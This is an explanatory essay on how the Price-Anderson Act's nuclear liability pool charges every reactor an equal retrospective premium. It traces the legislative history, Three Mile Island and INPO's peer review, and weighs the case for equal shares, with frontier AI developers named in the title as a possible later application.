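# Equal retrospective premiums in the Price-Anderson reactor insurance pool, and whether they would suit frontier AI developers

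## How the reactor insurance pool works and what each reactor owes

The Price-Anderson Act is the United States law that determines who compensates the public after an accident at a civilian nuclear plant. Congress passed it in 1957 to ensure there would be money for victims and to free a young industry from the threat of ruinous claims. Congress has renewed the act several times since, and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, administers the act for the power industry.

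After a reactor accident, the insurers of the site where it happened pay claims up to $500 million. The owners of all the large reactors in the country then pay an equal sum for each reactor they own, up to about $158 million per reactor. If claims run higher, the owners pay a surcharge of at most 5 percent. Their liability ends there, and Congress has undertaken to consider further relief. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same rate per reactor as an owner whose plants have never had a serious incident.

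### The site's own insurance

A company licensed to operate a large reactor, meaning one able to generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, must carry private liability insurance. This insurance covers harm to other people, not damage to the policyholder's own property, and forms the first tier of coverage, called the primary layer. The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the maximum coverage that private insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". The NRC sets the amount by regulation. It has been $500 million since January 1, 2024, up from $450 million.

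One policy covers a whole site, so a plant with three reactors carries $500 million of primary insurance rather than $1.5 billion. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a group of property and casualty insurers, writes all these policies. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, puts the average premium for a site at about $1.5 million a year.

The insurance covers injury, illness, death, lost or damaged property, and evacuees' living expenses. It also covers anyone else who might be legally responsible, such as the reactor's designer or the supplier of a faulty valve, so victims need to claim only against the plant's operator. The act does not cover damage to the plant itself, which operators insure separately under an NRC rule that requires at least $1.06 billion of property cover at each reactor site.

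### The pool behind it

Ordinary insurance collects premiums first and pays losses out of them. In the second tier, or secondary layer, owners pay nothing toward losses until an accident has happened and the resulting claims exceed the primary layer or look likely to. Each owner then owes a retrospective premium, which the statute calls a deferred premium, and this money goes to victims.

The NRC describes this tier as containing about $15 billion, which could mislead a casual reader because the tier consists of promises to pay, not an existing fund. ANI, which writes the primary policy and administers the secondary one, defines the secondary policy's limit as the amount of premium actually collected.

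The NRC sets the binding limits in 10 CFR 140.11, whose current text appears in eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*. For each accident, an owner can owe at most $158,026,000 per reactor, before any surcharge, and at most $24,714,000 per reactor in any one calendar year. Congress wrote lower base amounts into the act in 2005 ($95.8 million and $15 million), and the NRC raises them for inflation at least every five years.

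In July 2025 the NRC counted 95 reactors in the pool, of which 94 were operating. The other, San Onofre Unit 1 in California, no longer runs but still participates. Multiplying 95 by $158,026,000 gives $15.01 billion, which agrees with the agency's round figure. Adding the primary layer brings the total to $15.5 billion, the figure given in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

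For an accident that causes claims of L million dollars, where L is more than 500, the charge for each reactor before any surcharge is:

**charge per reactor = (L − 500) ÷ 95, up to a maximum of 158.026**

Under the regulation, each licensee pays its "pro rata share", which could mean a share based on electricity output, insured value or number of reactors. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that the consulting firm ICF prepared for the NRC, calculates the share by dividing the maximum that one licensee could owe by the maximum that all licensees together could owe. Both amounts depend only on the number of participating reactors, so a company with one reactor pays 1/95 of the pool's bill and a company with ten pays 10/95. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes the losses as "assessed equally" against all the large reactors.

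Each reactor therefore owes an equal share, but each company does not. Two alternatives recur in debates about liability pools. An activity-based share grows with size or output, so a reactor with twice the generating capacity would owe twice as much. A risk-rated share depends on how likely a member is to cause a loss and how large that loss would be. The Price-Anderson formula does not account for capacity, design, nearby population, an operator's inspection record or fault.

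### A $3 billion accident

Suppose an accident at a single-reactor plant leads to $3 billion in valid claims from the public. The plant's primary insurance pays the first $500 million. The remaining $2.5 billion is split equally among 95 reactors, which comes to about $26.3 million each.

That is slightly more than the annual cap allows, so the owners pay in two installments: $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and $1.6 million in the second. A company with ten reactors owes $263 million in all. The company whose reactor caused the accident owes $26.3 million, or about 1 percent of the pool's bill, and its competitors and peers pay the other 99 percent. (It also has a wrecked plant, but that loss lies outside the pool.)

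The table applies the same rule to accidents of other sizes, with the 5 percent surcharge added in the last row.

| Claims by the public | Primary layer pays | Pool pays | Charge per reactor | Calendar years needed to pay | Claims left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5.3 million | 1 | none |
| $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $26.3 million | 2 | none |
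| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $100.0 million | 5 | none |
| $15.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.0 billion | $158.0 million | 7 | none |
| $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | 7 | $3.7 billion |

Every reactor owes the standard maximum once claims reach about $15.5 billion. Up to that point, each additional $95 million in claims adds $1 million to each reactor's charge. If one reactor left the pool, the charge in the $3 billion case would rise only to $26.6 million, but the total available after a very large accident would fall by $158 million.

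An American accident could reach the maximum, judging by the estimates that plant operators submitted when renewing their licenses. Arceneaux and colleagues gathered these estimates and took from each the most extreme accident by offsite economic cost. The results ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, and the maximum falls well within that range. If all of those costs became valid claims, the lowest estimate would mean a charge of about $58 million per reactor, while the highest would exhaust both layers and the surcharge and leave about $40 billion unpaid. These are projections for very unlikely events, and economic cost is not the same as legal liability.

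The annual cap protects owners from a sudden demand for cash, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it could slow payments to the public. With 95 reactors paying $24.7 million each, the pool can raise about $2.35 billion a year for one accident. If all the claims in the $3 billion example came due at once, the primary insurance and the first year's premiums would together be about $150 million short. In an accident that used up both layers, they would supply only about 18 percent of the total.

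When the annual limit on premiums leaves too little to pay valid claims, the law requires the NRC either to ask Congress to appropriate the difference or, where an appropriation act allows, to borrow it from the Treasury. Later retrospective premiums repay the advance with interest. The owners thus get several years to pay, and federal credit covers the claims in the meantime if Congress approves the money.

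### When claims exceed both layers

If claims and authorized legal costs exceed the two layers combined, each owner also pays the surcharge, an equal share of the excess up to 5 percent of the standard maximum. That limit is about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million across the pool. The full surcharge raises the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion, which caps the liability of the plant's owner and everyone else the act protects.

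A federal court takes control of the money when it finds that claims may exceed this limit. After that, insurers and other payers need the court's approval to pay out more than 15 percent of the total (15 percent is about $2.4 billion). The court must also divide the available money among injuries, property damage and illnesses that may appear only years later. Otherwise, the earliest claimants could use up the fund before slow-developing cancers are discovered.

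Within 90 days of the court's finding, the President must send Congress an estimate of the uncovered damage, recommendations for finding the money, and at least one plan for "full and prompt compensation". In the act, Congress promises to review the accident thoroughly and to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary". But the act appropriates no money for this and doesn't specify a source of funds, so compensation for victims above $16.3 billion would depend on a vote taken after the accident.

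What the owners would owe would also be unsettled. Congress expressly kept the power to raise the extra money by taxing the same licensees, and the act has no formula for dividing such a tax, so the shares could be equal or unequal.

All of these limits apply per accident. The Congressional Research Service considers a case like Fukushima, where three reactors at one Japanese plant released radiation in 2011, and treats it as three incidents. The total available would then be $47.8 billion, because the pool could charge every reactor three times. The annual cap would also triple, to about $74 million per reactor.

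### What secures the promise to pay

Because the pool collects premiums only after a disaster, it depends on its members still having the money to pay. 10 CFR 140.21 therefore requires each licensee to show the NRC, when it receives its license and once a year afterward, that it can pay the premium for every reactor it operates. The licensee can use a surety bond (a third party's guarantee), a letter of credit, a revolving loan arrangement, government securities in escrow, or another guarantee the NRC approves. It can also file a certified financial statement showing enough spare cash flow to pay within three months, a cash reserve, or a mix of the two. The financial statement appears to be the least demanding option because it lets a solvent company rely on its general earnings without setting money aside.

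If an owner still fails to pay, ANI has a contingent duty to advance the unpaid premiums, which it recovers with interest under a bonding agreement. The government backs up ANI through an agreement that every owner of a large reactor signs. Under that agreement, the NRC pays premiums that the owner has not paid, and the owner reimburses the NRC. Such a payment gives the United States a lien, or legal claim, on all of the owner's property until the owner settles the debt.

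The NRC can also act against the operating license. If it finds that the owner is able to repay but has not done so within 120 days of being told, it will move to suspend the license for 30 days. If the debt is still unpaid after that, it may terminate the license. The threat works best on an owner whose plant is profitable. An owner that cannot pay does not meet the condition for suspension, and the lien may be worth little if other creditors also have claims.

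Members of the pool share accident losses, but they do not have to cover another member's debt if it defaults. The act limits what each licensee may owe to its pro rata share of the claims, so the risk of a default falls on ANI and the taxpayer.

### Relief for hardship

Congress lets the NRC reduce the standard annual charge case by case. The NRC can lower a year's payment for any reactor if more than one nuclear incident occurs in the same calendar year. It can also lower the payment for a company that operates more than one reactor if the full amount would cause "undue financial hardship" to the company or its electricity customers.

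Neither ground concerns safety. An operator with several reactors and a poor safety record can get a reduction if its finances are weak enough, but an excellent record does not qualify a financially healthy operator for one. The NRC also cannot use this power to charge a careless operator more.

This kind of relief defers payment without reducing the amount owed before interest. The owner must pay the deferred amount within a reasonable time, with interest at a rate that the Treasury Secretary sets from the yield on comparable federal debt. For a company in trouble, that is a cheap loan.

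The restriction to companies with several reactors may exist because each reactor owes a separate share, so companies with more reactors face larger bills. An operator of ten reactors could face a demand for $247 million in a single year, while the owner of one reactor could face at most $24.7 million for the same accident.

Arceneaux and colleagues tested different levels of assessment against the accounts of selected licensees and concluded that the most these companies could afford in a year was between $20 million and $50 million. Above $50 million, smaller licensees and those with several reactors might show signs of being unable to pay. One accident would bring an annual charge of $24.7 million per reactor, near the bottom of the range. Two in the same year would raise the charge to $49.4 million, just below the top, which helps explain why Congress made a second accident a ground for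 relief.

### Three Mile Island

The secondary layer has never paid a claim. It came closest after the largest nuclear accident in the United States, which began on March 28, 1979, when part of the reactor core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The resulting claims stayed well within the primary layer.

The insurers' representatives reached Harrisburg, the state capital, the next day and opened an office there on March 31, according to *Position Statement #54*, in which the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, argues for keeping the act. By April 2 they had advanced money to 2,400 people. The insurers eventually paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 claimants for evacuation expenses and about $92,000 more to 636 people for lost wages.

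The insurers paid the larger sums later, through the courts. In September 1981 they settled a consolidated lawsuit by putting $20 million into a fund for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million into a public health fund for the area. Litigation continued until 2003. In total the insurers spent about $71 million, with about $42 million going to compensation and the rest to handling and defending claims.

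The primary layer was $140 million when the accident began, though some accounts give $160 million, the figure in an NRC rule published nine days later. Claims used about half of the layer, and the owners of other reactors did not have to contribute. Cleaning up the damaged unit cost about $973 million over 12 years, but the act did not cover damage to the plant itself.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that the primary layer can get cash to evacuees within days, but it didn't test the pool. Nobody has yet had to collect a retrospective premium from 95 reactors at once, so it is unknown how willingly the owners would pay for an accident at someone else's plant.

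## How Congress came to charge every reactor the same amount

For roughly the first twenty years of the Price-Anderson Act, a reactor owner owed nothing when someone else's reactor failed. The federal government backed each plant's private insurance with its own guarantee. In 1975 Congress began replacing that guarantee with a charge on the industry and let the NRC charge less hazardous reactors less, a power Congress repealed in 1988. The committee behind the 1975 amendments explained in detail how large the charge should be, but not why the standard amount should be the same for every reactor.

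### The federal guarantee of 1957

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but uncertainty over liability slowed their entry, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown 2021), a study written for the Energy Department's contractors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required each plant operator to buy as much liability insurance as the market would sell, then $60 million. The government promised to cover up to $500 million more, and the act capped liability at the combined $560 million.

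The $500 million was a political compromise. James Ramey, executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, recalled in 1983 that he had proposed it as a midpoint between industry figures who wanted an unlimited federal guarantee and members of Congress who wanted none.

The government charged operators a fee for its promise, and the fee rose with the reactor's size. Before the 1975 amendments, the operator of a commercial reactor paid $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, the heat the reactor could produce. The operator of a reactor rated at 3,000 megawatts of heat paid $90,000 a year, and the operator of one rated at 1,000 megawatts paid $30,000. When Congress added the retrospective premium in 1975, which was the same for every reactor by default, it kept the older fee and allowed the NRC to lower it as private coverage grew. For a time, the same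 section of law contained both charges.

### Moving the risk onto the industry

By 1975 insurers were offering $125 million of coverage per site, and the government's share had fallen to $435 million. The Joint Committee wanted to reduce that share to zero. Its reasons appear in a report included in the White House's *H.R. 8631* (1975), a file prepared for President Ford's decision on the bill. The committee had always thought the industry should eventually carry its own risks, and it now judged the industry nearly mature enough to do so. Ending the guarantee abruptly seemed unwise because only 54 reactors had operating licenses.

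The idea of a retrospective premium came from the nuclear insurance pools. Two studies discussed it, and Congress adopted a modified version. The committee listed several rival plans, including a "contingent fee" drafted by staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor) and proposals from a law professor, a former commission lawyer, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner and Senator Mike Gravel. Its report did not describe these plans, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them would have charged reactors according to risk.

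In *Public Law 94-197* (1975), Congress required a standard premium of between $2 million and $5 million per reactor for each accident. The committee explained that it set the floor at $2 million so that the federal guarantee would end as soon as practical, preferably by 1985. It set the ceiling at $5 million so that a large potential debt would not make it harder for smaller utilities to raise capital.

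Some state constitutions forbid public bodies to lend their credit, and witnesses for publicly owned utilities feared that a duty to pay for another company's accident would count as lending. The committee answered that the charge was an insurance premium like any other and did not make one licensee responsible for another's debts. It also let the NRC limit the annual charge per reactor, partly to defend the scheme against a constitutional challenge.

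Other passages in the report suggest why risk-rated charges may not have seemed urgent. The committee cited a new federal study that estimated that 100 reactors together had about a one in a thousand chance per year of an accident causing $150 million in damage. If that was right, the pool would almost never have to pay. The committee also said that insurance concepts work less well for rare events with large consequences, and it described the NRC's licensing and inspections as an "unprecedented program of loss prevention". But it made these points while discussing how much protection the public needed and how the act compared with federal disaster programs, and did not offer them as reasons for a flat premium.

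The report does include the case for making a nuclear operator bear its own costs. It quotes a Columbia University study that judged liability arrangements by four criteria, including spreading the loss widely and making the responsible activity pay for it. The study found that letting the act expire would fail to spread the loss and would only partly make the responsible activity pay, since the whole loss could fall on one utility and its customers, or on victims who failed to recover damages. This supports sharing the cost of an accident, but it leaves open how large each member's share should be.

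### Choosing the amount

Congress left the choice between $2 million and $5 million to the NRC, which commissioned a study from a finance professor at the University of Colorado. Melcher (1976), in *Financial Implications of Retrospective Premium Assessments on Electric Utilities*, examined how different charges would affect utilities' accounts and whether the utilities would have the cash to pay.

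The utilities could not easily take on new obligations. Their return on shareholders' equity had fallen from 12.6 percent in 1965 to 10.7 percent in 1974. Of 131 utilities with rated bonds, 79 held one of the two highest ratings in 1965 but only 44 did in 1975. They also expected to need around $400 billion of outside financing by 1989.

Melcher compared possible charges with a forecast of how many reactors would be running. He found that a $2 million charge would be too low to end the federal guarantee by 1985, but $3 million would be enough if the forecast held. The table extends his comparison to each whole-million amount in the range, assuming that the primary layer stayed at $125 million and the pool had to supply the other $435 million.

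| Charge per reactor | Reactors needed to replace the guarantee | First year the forecast reaches that number |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 218 | 1988 |
| $3 million | 145 | 1984 |
| $4 million | 109 | 1982 |
| $5 million | 87 | 1981 |

The NRC appears to have chosen $5 million, the most it could charge. Brown puts the total protection for a power plant at about $715 million just before the 1988 amendments. If the primary layer was still the $160 million the NRC had recognized in 1979, the pool accounted for about $555 million, which fits a charge of $5 million for each of 111 reactors.

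The higher figure mattered because the forecast was much too high. It predicted 238 reactors running by 1988, more than twice the 111 that this calculation implies. At $3 million each, 111 reactors would have supplied $333 million, and the government would still have been guaranteeing about $67 million per accident.

### The power to charge safer reactors less

The 1975 law made equal charges the default but allowed exceptions. Congress set a range for the "standard deferred premium" and authorized the NRC to set lower amounts for individual reactors based on "size, location, and other factors pertaining to the hazard". The word "standard" fits this arrangement because it marks the ordinary amount, which the NRC could lower.

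This came close to permitting risk rating. The NRC could give a discount to a small reactor far from any city, but it could not charge a dangerous one more than the standard amount. It could still have varied premiums widely by setting the standard at $5 million and reducing it for most reactors. The named factors did not include an operator's safety record. That record might have qualified as another factor "pertaining to the hazard", but the phrase fits a reactor's physical characteristics more naturally than its management.

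The committee explained briefly that the power was there in case the NRC found such variations "warranted". Officials at the Office of Management and Budget, who summarized the bill for Ford, thought the NRC could also reduce premiums as new reactors joined the pool and each one's share of a loss shrank. Unlike such variations, that reduction would lower everyone's charge together.

Discounts also faced a financial obstacle, though the committee did not mention it. While the federal guarantee lasted, the government owed whatever the primary layer and the pool failed to supply, up to $560 million. If 100 reactors owed $3 million each and the primary layer was $125 million, the government would have been exposed to $135 million. If the NRC had then cut the charge by a third for half the reactors, that exposure would have risen to $185 million. Discounts for safe reactors would have come at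 the taxpayer's expense and delayed the main purpose of the bill.

The phrase "industry retrospective rating plan" can mislead readers who know ordinary commercial insurance, where a retrospectively rated policy adjusts a customer's premium to that customer's own losses, so a careless firm ends up paying more. Under Price-Anderson, losses at any covered reactor can trigger the charge, and the word "industry" marks this difference. Congress described the plan only by when the premiums fall due, and the phrase does not require the NRC to rate individual reactors.

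### What Congress removed in 1988

The *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988* replaced the old range with a single ceiling of $63 million per reactor for each accident. An owner could owe no more than $10 million of this in any one year, and the act provided for inflation adjustments. By Brown's figures, the total available after a power plant accident rose from about $715 million to $7.3 billion.

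The same act deleted the NRC's power to set lower premiums based on a reactor's size, location and hazard. The deletion is easy to miss because the act identifies the deleted text only as "the fifth and sixth sentences" of the subsection. In the 1975 version, the fifth sentence allowed the NRC to set an annual limit and the sixth allowed the lower premiums. Congress replaced them with a fixed annual limit and the NRC's present power to defer payments.

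The act does not give a reason for the change. A plausible explanation is that Congress rewrote the exceptions to address affordability, which had become the pressing issue because the charge was now twelve times as large. Congress also gave up the power to vary the premium just as hazard discounts would have begun to matter to owners. A one-third discount was worth at most $1.7 million per reactor under the old ceiling and would have been worth $21 million under the new one.

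While the renewal was pending, Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that the act provided far too little money for a serious accident and that deferred premiums did not allocate the insurance risk fairly. Congress did much to address the first complaint but kept the deferred premiums.

Congress did consider making parties at fault pay more under another part of the act. The Energy Department indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear sites, and some legislators wanted those contractors to be financially responsible for serious misconduct. According to Brown, Congress refused in 1988 to withdraw coverage in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. It also rejected a subrogation provision, which would have let the government recover its payments from a contractor at fault, and instead strengthened civil and criminal penalties. The House tried again during the renewal that ended in 2005,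 but the final law omitted its proposal. These votes concerned federal contractors rather than reactor owners, but they show that Congress chose to punish misconduct through penalties without making the compensation system depend on fault.

### Whether the law requires equal charges

The premium provisions do not explicitly require all reactors to owe the same amount. The current text, in the U.S. Code, limits the premium to both an inflation-adjusted maximum per reactor and the licensee's "pro rata share" of the claims. The act does not define "pro rata share."

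If the NRC tied each reactor's share to its generating capacity or expected harm, a large reactor could owe more than a small one for the same accident, as long as neither share exceeded the maximum.

The history of the text makes this argument weak, particularly for charges based on hazard. Congress once explicitly allowed the NRC to consider size, location and hazard in setting these premiums, then removed that power. It kept nearly identical words elsewhere in the same subsection that let the NRC require less primary insurance from licensees other than large reactors. The only relief still available to large reactors under the act is deferral, on grounds unrelated to safety. A court would probably infer that Congress meant to exclude safety discounts.

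Later legislators also understood the shares to be equal. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, in *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 2005* (2005), wrote that damages above the primary layer would be "assessed equally against all covered commercial reactors". That year, Congress changed the statute so that certain groups of small reactors would count as one reactor, instead of leaving the NRC to adjust their shares.

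Even if the NRC had some discretion left, the pro rata limit would make discounts difficult. If each of 95 reactors has an equal pro rata share, none can owe more than 1/95 of the pool's bill, so the pool cannot charge some members more to make up for discounts to others. In a $3 billion accident, letting 19 reactors pay half their shares would leave the pool about $250 million short. To vary the charges and still pay all the claims, the NRC would also have to change what "pro rata" means.

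The best reading is that the act requires equal shares in practice, although its wording sets ceilings. The NRC could not lawfully charge a careless operator more than the maximum, and it would have difficulty defending a discount for a careful one. The act less clearly rules out a formula based on reactor capacity, because Congress never defined the proportion, but such a formula would contradict decades of shared understanding. A dependable change to charges based on either care or capacity would need new legislation.

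### The renewals since 1988

Inflation adjustments had already raised the 1988 figure by more than half, to $95.8 million, when Congress wrote that amount into the statute in 2005. Congress also raised the annual limit from $10 million to $15 million. The pool then had 103 reactors, and the Senate committee put the total available at about $10.7 billion, including the surcharge.

The Senate committee did not mention any proposal for risk-based premiums when it explained its bill. It heard witnesses from the NRC, Congress's audit office, the industry and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of nuclear safety regulation. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, and Senator Barbara Boxer asked to be recorded against it. Congress then passed its version of the amendments as part of the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

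Since then the NRC has raised the charge by formula. *Inflation Adjustment to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2008) raised both limits by 16.82 percent, the rise in consumer prices since August 2003. The maximum charge went from $95.8 million to $111.9 million and the annual limit from $15 million to $17.5 million. The NRC did not ask for public comment because, it said, it had "no discretion in these matters" and was only doing arithmetic. The public therefore has no chance to argue during these adjustments that some reactors should pay more than others.

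The 2005 law also required the NRC to report by the end of 2021 on whether Congress should continue or change the act, and the NRC recommended renewal. In *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, NRC chairman Hanson (2021) approved a draft with chapters on restoring the federal guarantee for large reactors, reviewing the indemnity fees and judging whether owners could afford higher retrospective premiums. No chapter covered varying those premiums by hazard or safety record. The agency was still studying roughly what Melcher had studied 45 years earlier, and the draft devotes a subsection to his method.

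Congress renewed the act in March 2024 through an appropriations law, though the extension is sometimes credited to the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear licensing law passed that summer. The renewal did not change how accident costs are divided, and in February 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described the assessment as equal across reactors.

The act's renewal dates put little pressure on Congress to reconsider charging every reactor the same amount, because an expiry affects new plants and leaves owners already in the pool owing equal shares. When the act lapsed for new power plants between the end of 2003 and August 2005, existing reactors stayed in the pool on the same terms.

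## The case for equal shares

Congress never explained why every reactor should owe the same amount, so the case for the rule has to be drawn from what executives, regulators and scholars have said about the industry, and from how the system works. The most ambitious claim is that owners who must pay for one another's accidents will keep one another safe. Supporters can also argue that an equal charge is simple to run, treats plants with the same kind of license alike, and spares weak plants an extra bill when they need money for repairs.

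### Owners who watch one another

Today a $3 billion accident at another company's plant would cost the owner of ten reactors $263 million, however well it ran its own. The owner can reduce that risk only by getting other companies to make their plants safer. Jack Devanney, a blogger who favors nuclear power and distrusts its regulators, believes this is why American operators began to police themselves. He says they saw after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 that Price-Anderson had made them one another's insurers, which he calls "a suicide pact". In his account, that led them to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews and rates its members' plants.

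In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of this change, Joseph Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to industry leaders' belief that a disaster at one plant would seriously harm all the others, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. That harm goes beyond the retrospective premium, since an accident could also turn the public against nuclear power, bring stricter regulation or frighten lenders.

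When INPO's founders described their motives to the NRC in March 1980, William Lee, INPO's chairman and the president of Duke Power, admitted that utilities had treated compliance with regulations as if it were safety (NRC transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). The utilities had begun planning INPO within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident. By the time of the meeting, 54 of about 64 eligible companies had paid their dues, and none had refused.

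INPO planned to compare each plant with the best practice found anywhere in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum. Its president, the retired admiral Dennis Wilkinson, intended to send about six people to a plant for one or two weeks to examine management, training, maintenance, radiation controls and emergency plans. Some would be on loan from other utilities, so they would take home what they learned.

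The reviews later grew, and by 2010 a team had about 20 members. Roughly a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one review. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and another week or two writing up and discussing their findings. INPO reviewed every site about once every two years. After each review, the plant's managers had to explain how they would fix each problem, and INPO followed up more closely at the plants that performed worst.

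INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At its annual conference for chief executives, INPO's president told them every site's grade in a closed session. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the owners of sites with a 1.

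This puts pressure on people with the authority to spend money and replace managers. An executive quoted by Claims Journal (2010) said that companies "sink or swim together" and that he returned calls from INPO's chief executive immediately. The conference continues, and a photograph in Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) shows the NRC's chairman, David Wright, in a public conversation there with INPO's Jeff Place in November 2025.

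The case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where some employees slept on the job, shows both INPO's influence and its limits. From December 1984, INPO reported serious problems there and found the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, inadequate. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), citing Rees, credits INPO with causing the dismissals by taking its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the NRC. But years of private pressure had failed before that, and only the NRC could order the plant to close.

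Outsiders can't easily check how strict the reviews are. Lee told the NRC at a 1980 meeting that every utility he had spoken to would publish its reports, but INPO later kept its assessments confidential. At the same meeting, Commissioner Peter Bradford warned that industry groups that regulate themselves sometimes protect "the lowest common denominator". INPO's executives can answer that a lax review leaves all of them exposed to the next accident, but this is persuasive only if they think that exposure is large.

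### Whether the premium created the pressure

When the utilities founded INPO, the most an owner could owe under Price-Anderson was $5 million per reactor for each accident. Owners were then setting up a separate mutual insurer, later called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover the cost of buying electricity while a damaged reactor was out of service. Its policy would pay $2 million a week in the first year of cover, so the maximum Price-Anderson charge equaled two and a half weeks of that benefit. The policy would cost an estimated $1.7 million per reactor every year. Fear of the Price-Anderson charge alone is unlikely to have led the whole industry to act within weeks.

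The founders gave the NRC broader reasons. Lee spoke of the companies' "interdependence" in safety and in nuclear energy's ability to contribute to the national supply. He expected utilities to follow INPO's recommendations partly because their ability to raise money would depend on it. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* also attributes the industry's support for INPO to its recognition that one utility's actions affect all of them. Those effects could include the premium, but the report doesn't single it out.

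One industry speaker at the 1980 meeting said that because he would owe a retrospective premium after an accident, he wanted to be sure that his colleagues were "just as good as I am". He was talking about the new mutual, however, not the Price-Anderson pool. His remark is good evidence that sharing losses can make an owner care about other plants, but it doesn't show that Price-Anderson had this effect.

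The timing also counts against Devanney's explanation. Congress created the retrospective premium in 1975. Devanney himself recounts that about 18 months before Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure, and a shift supervisor worked out the problem and prevented any damage. Nobody passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry. Owners were already liable for one another's accidents, yet they had no reliable system for sharing a warning that might have prevented the worst one.

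Operators have also organized peer review where they do not share liability. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, although most of them owe nothing to the American pool. Chemical companies had no comparable pool for accident claims, but they started a joint safety program, Responsible Care, in 1985, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Fear for an industry's reputation, or of what governments might do next, can evidently be enough to make companies work together on safety.

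Both fears were strong among American operators. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Mike Wallace (2011) draws on his career as a nuclear executive and lists the loss of public trust after Three Mile Island, the cancellation of 100 planned plants and 32 years without a new license. Trout names pooled risk as one cause of successful self-regulation, alongside peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulatory action.

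No study appears to have measured the premium's separate effect on safety. That effect is hard to isolate, partly because all owners have faced the same charge per reactor, so researchers can't compare them with a similar group that faced a smaller one. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988, but for all owners at once and after INPO had established itself.

The industry's general improvement doesn't settle the question either. According to Reliabilityweb, American reactors produced 48 percent of their potential output in 1971 and an average of 90 percent in the decade to about 2011. Devanney credits INPO with much of the improvement but attributes much of the increase in output in the 1980s to growing demand for electricity. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, although well-run plants tend to have fewer unplanned shutdowns.

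Even if equal shares do encourage owners to watch one another, unequal shares would too. Suppose the law charged the riskiest 19 of the 95 reactors twice as much as the others. After a $3 billion accident, each of the 19 would owe $43.9 million and each of the other 76 would owe $21.9 million, compared with $26.3 million under equal shares. The safer owners would keep five-sixths of their present stake in other companies' accidents, and the owners of the riskiest reactors would have a larger stake than they do now.

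Equal shares give the best operators, who have the most to teach, a somewhat larger financial reason to help the others than risk-based shares would. They may also make it easier for plant staff to be frank. INPO relies on people describing their mistakes to competitors, and they might say less if each admission could raise their company's bill. In 1980 Wilkinson expected utilities to have mixed feelings about turning INPO's evaluations into insurance grades. But NEIL now charges plants with better INPO ratings less for their own property and outage cover, so peer review can evidently work alongside some financial consequences.

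### A sum fixed in advance

The administrative argument is stronger. An owner can calculate the most it could owe by multiplying its number of reactors by a published amount. It can then arrange a guarantee for the first year's payment, and its lenders can allow for the debt.

With equal shares, the pool can calculate the charge per reactor after an accident from the total valid claims and the number of reactors, without deciding which owners were careful. If the shares depended on risk, a 20 percent increase in one reactor's rating could cost its owner another $31.6 million in a very large accident. For a company with ten reactors, the difference would be $316 million, enough to justify a legal challenge. Victims' claims from Three Mile Island took until 2003 to resolve, and a dispute among owners over who should pay could leave the pool short of money while victims waited.

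INPO's founders also divided their own costs without grading plants, charging each company a set amount per site and half as much per reactor. Lee confirmed that a plant's size made no difference, except that plants of 100 megawatts or less received special treatment because they might struggle to "carry the full burden". The Price-Anderson law already used a 100-megawatt threshold when the utilities founded INPO.

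A flat charge leaves few numbers to argue about because the same figure applies to every owner. Before the 2005 renewal, the NRC suggested raising the maximum annual charge per reactor from $10 million to $20 million. Its chairman, Richard Meserve, withdrew the suggestion as companies considered building new reactors or finishing abandoned ones.

Equal shares have these advantages mainly over shares decided by fault after an accident. The advantages are smaller over ratings that the NRC or an insurer would fix each year, because owners would still know their maximum in advance and could settle disputes before anyone was hurt. Equal shares have almost none of these advantages over shares based on generating capacity, which is already on record. For years, the government charged reactor owners by thermal capacity in return for its guarantee. The pool could also collect equal payments at first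 and adjust them later, so that victims would not have to wait for owners to settle their disputes.

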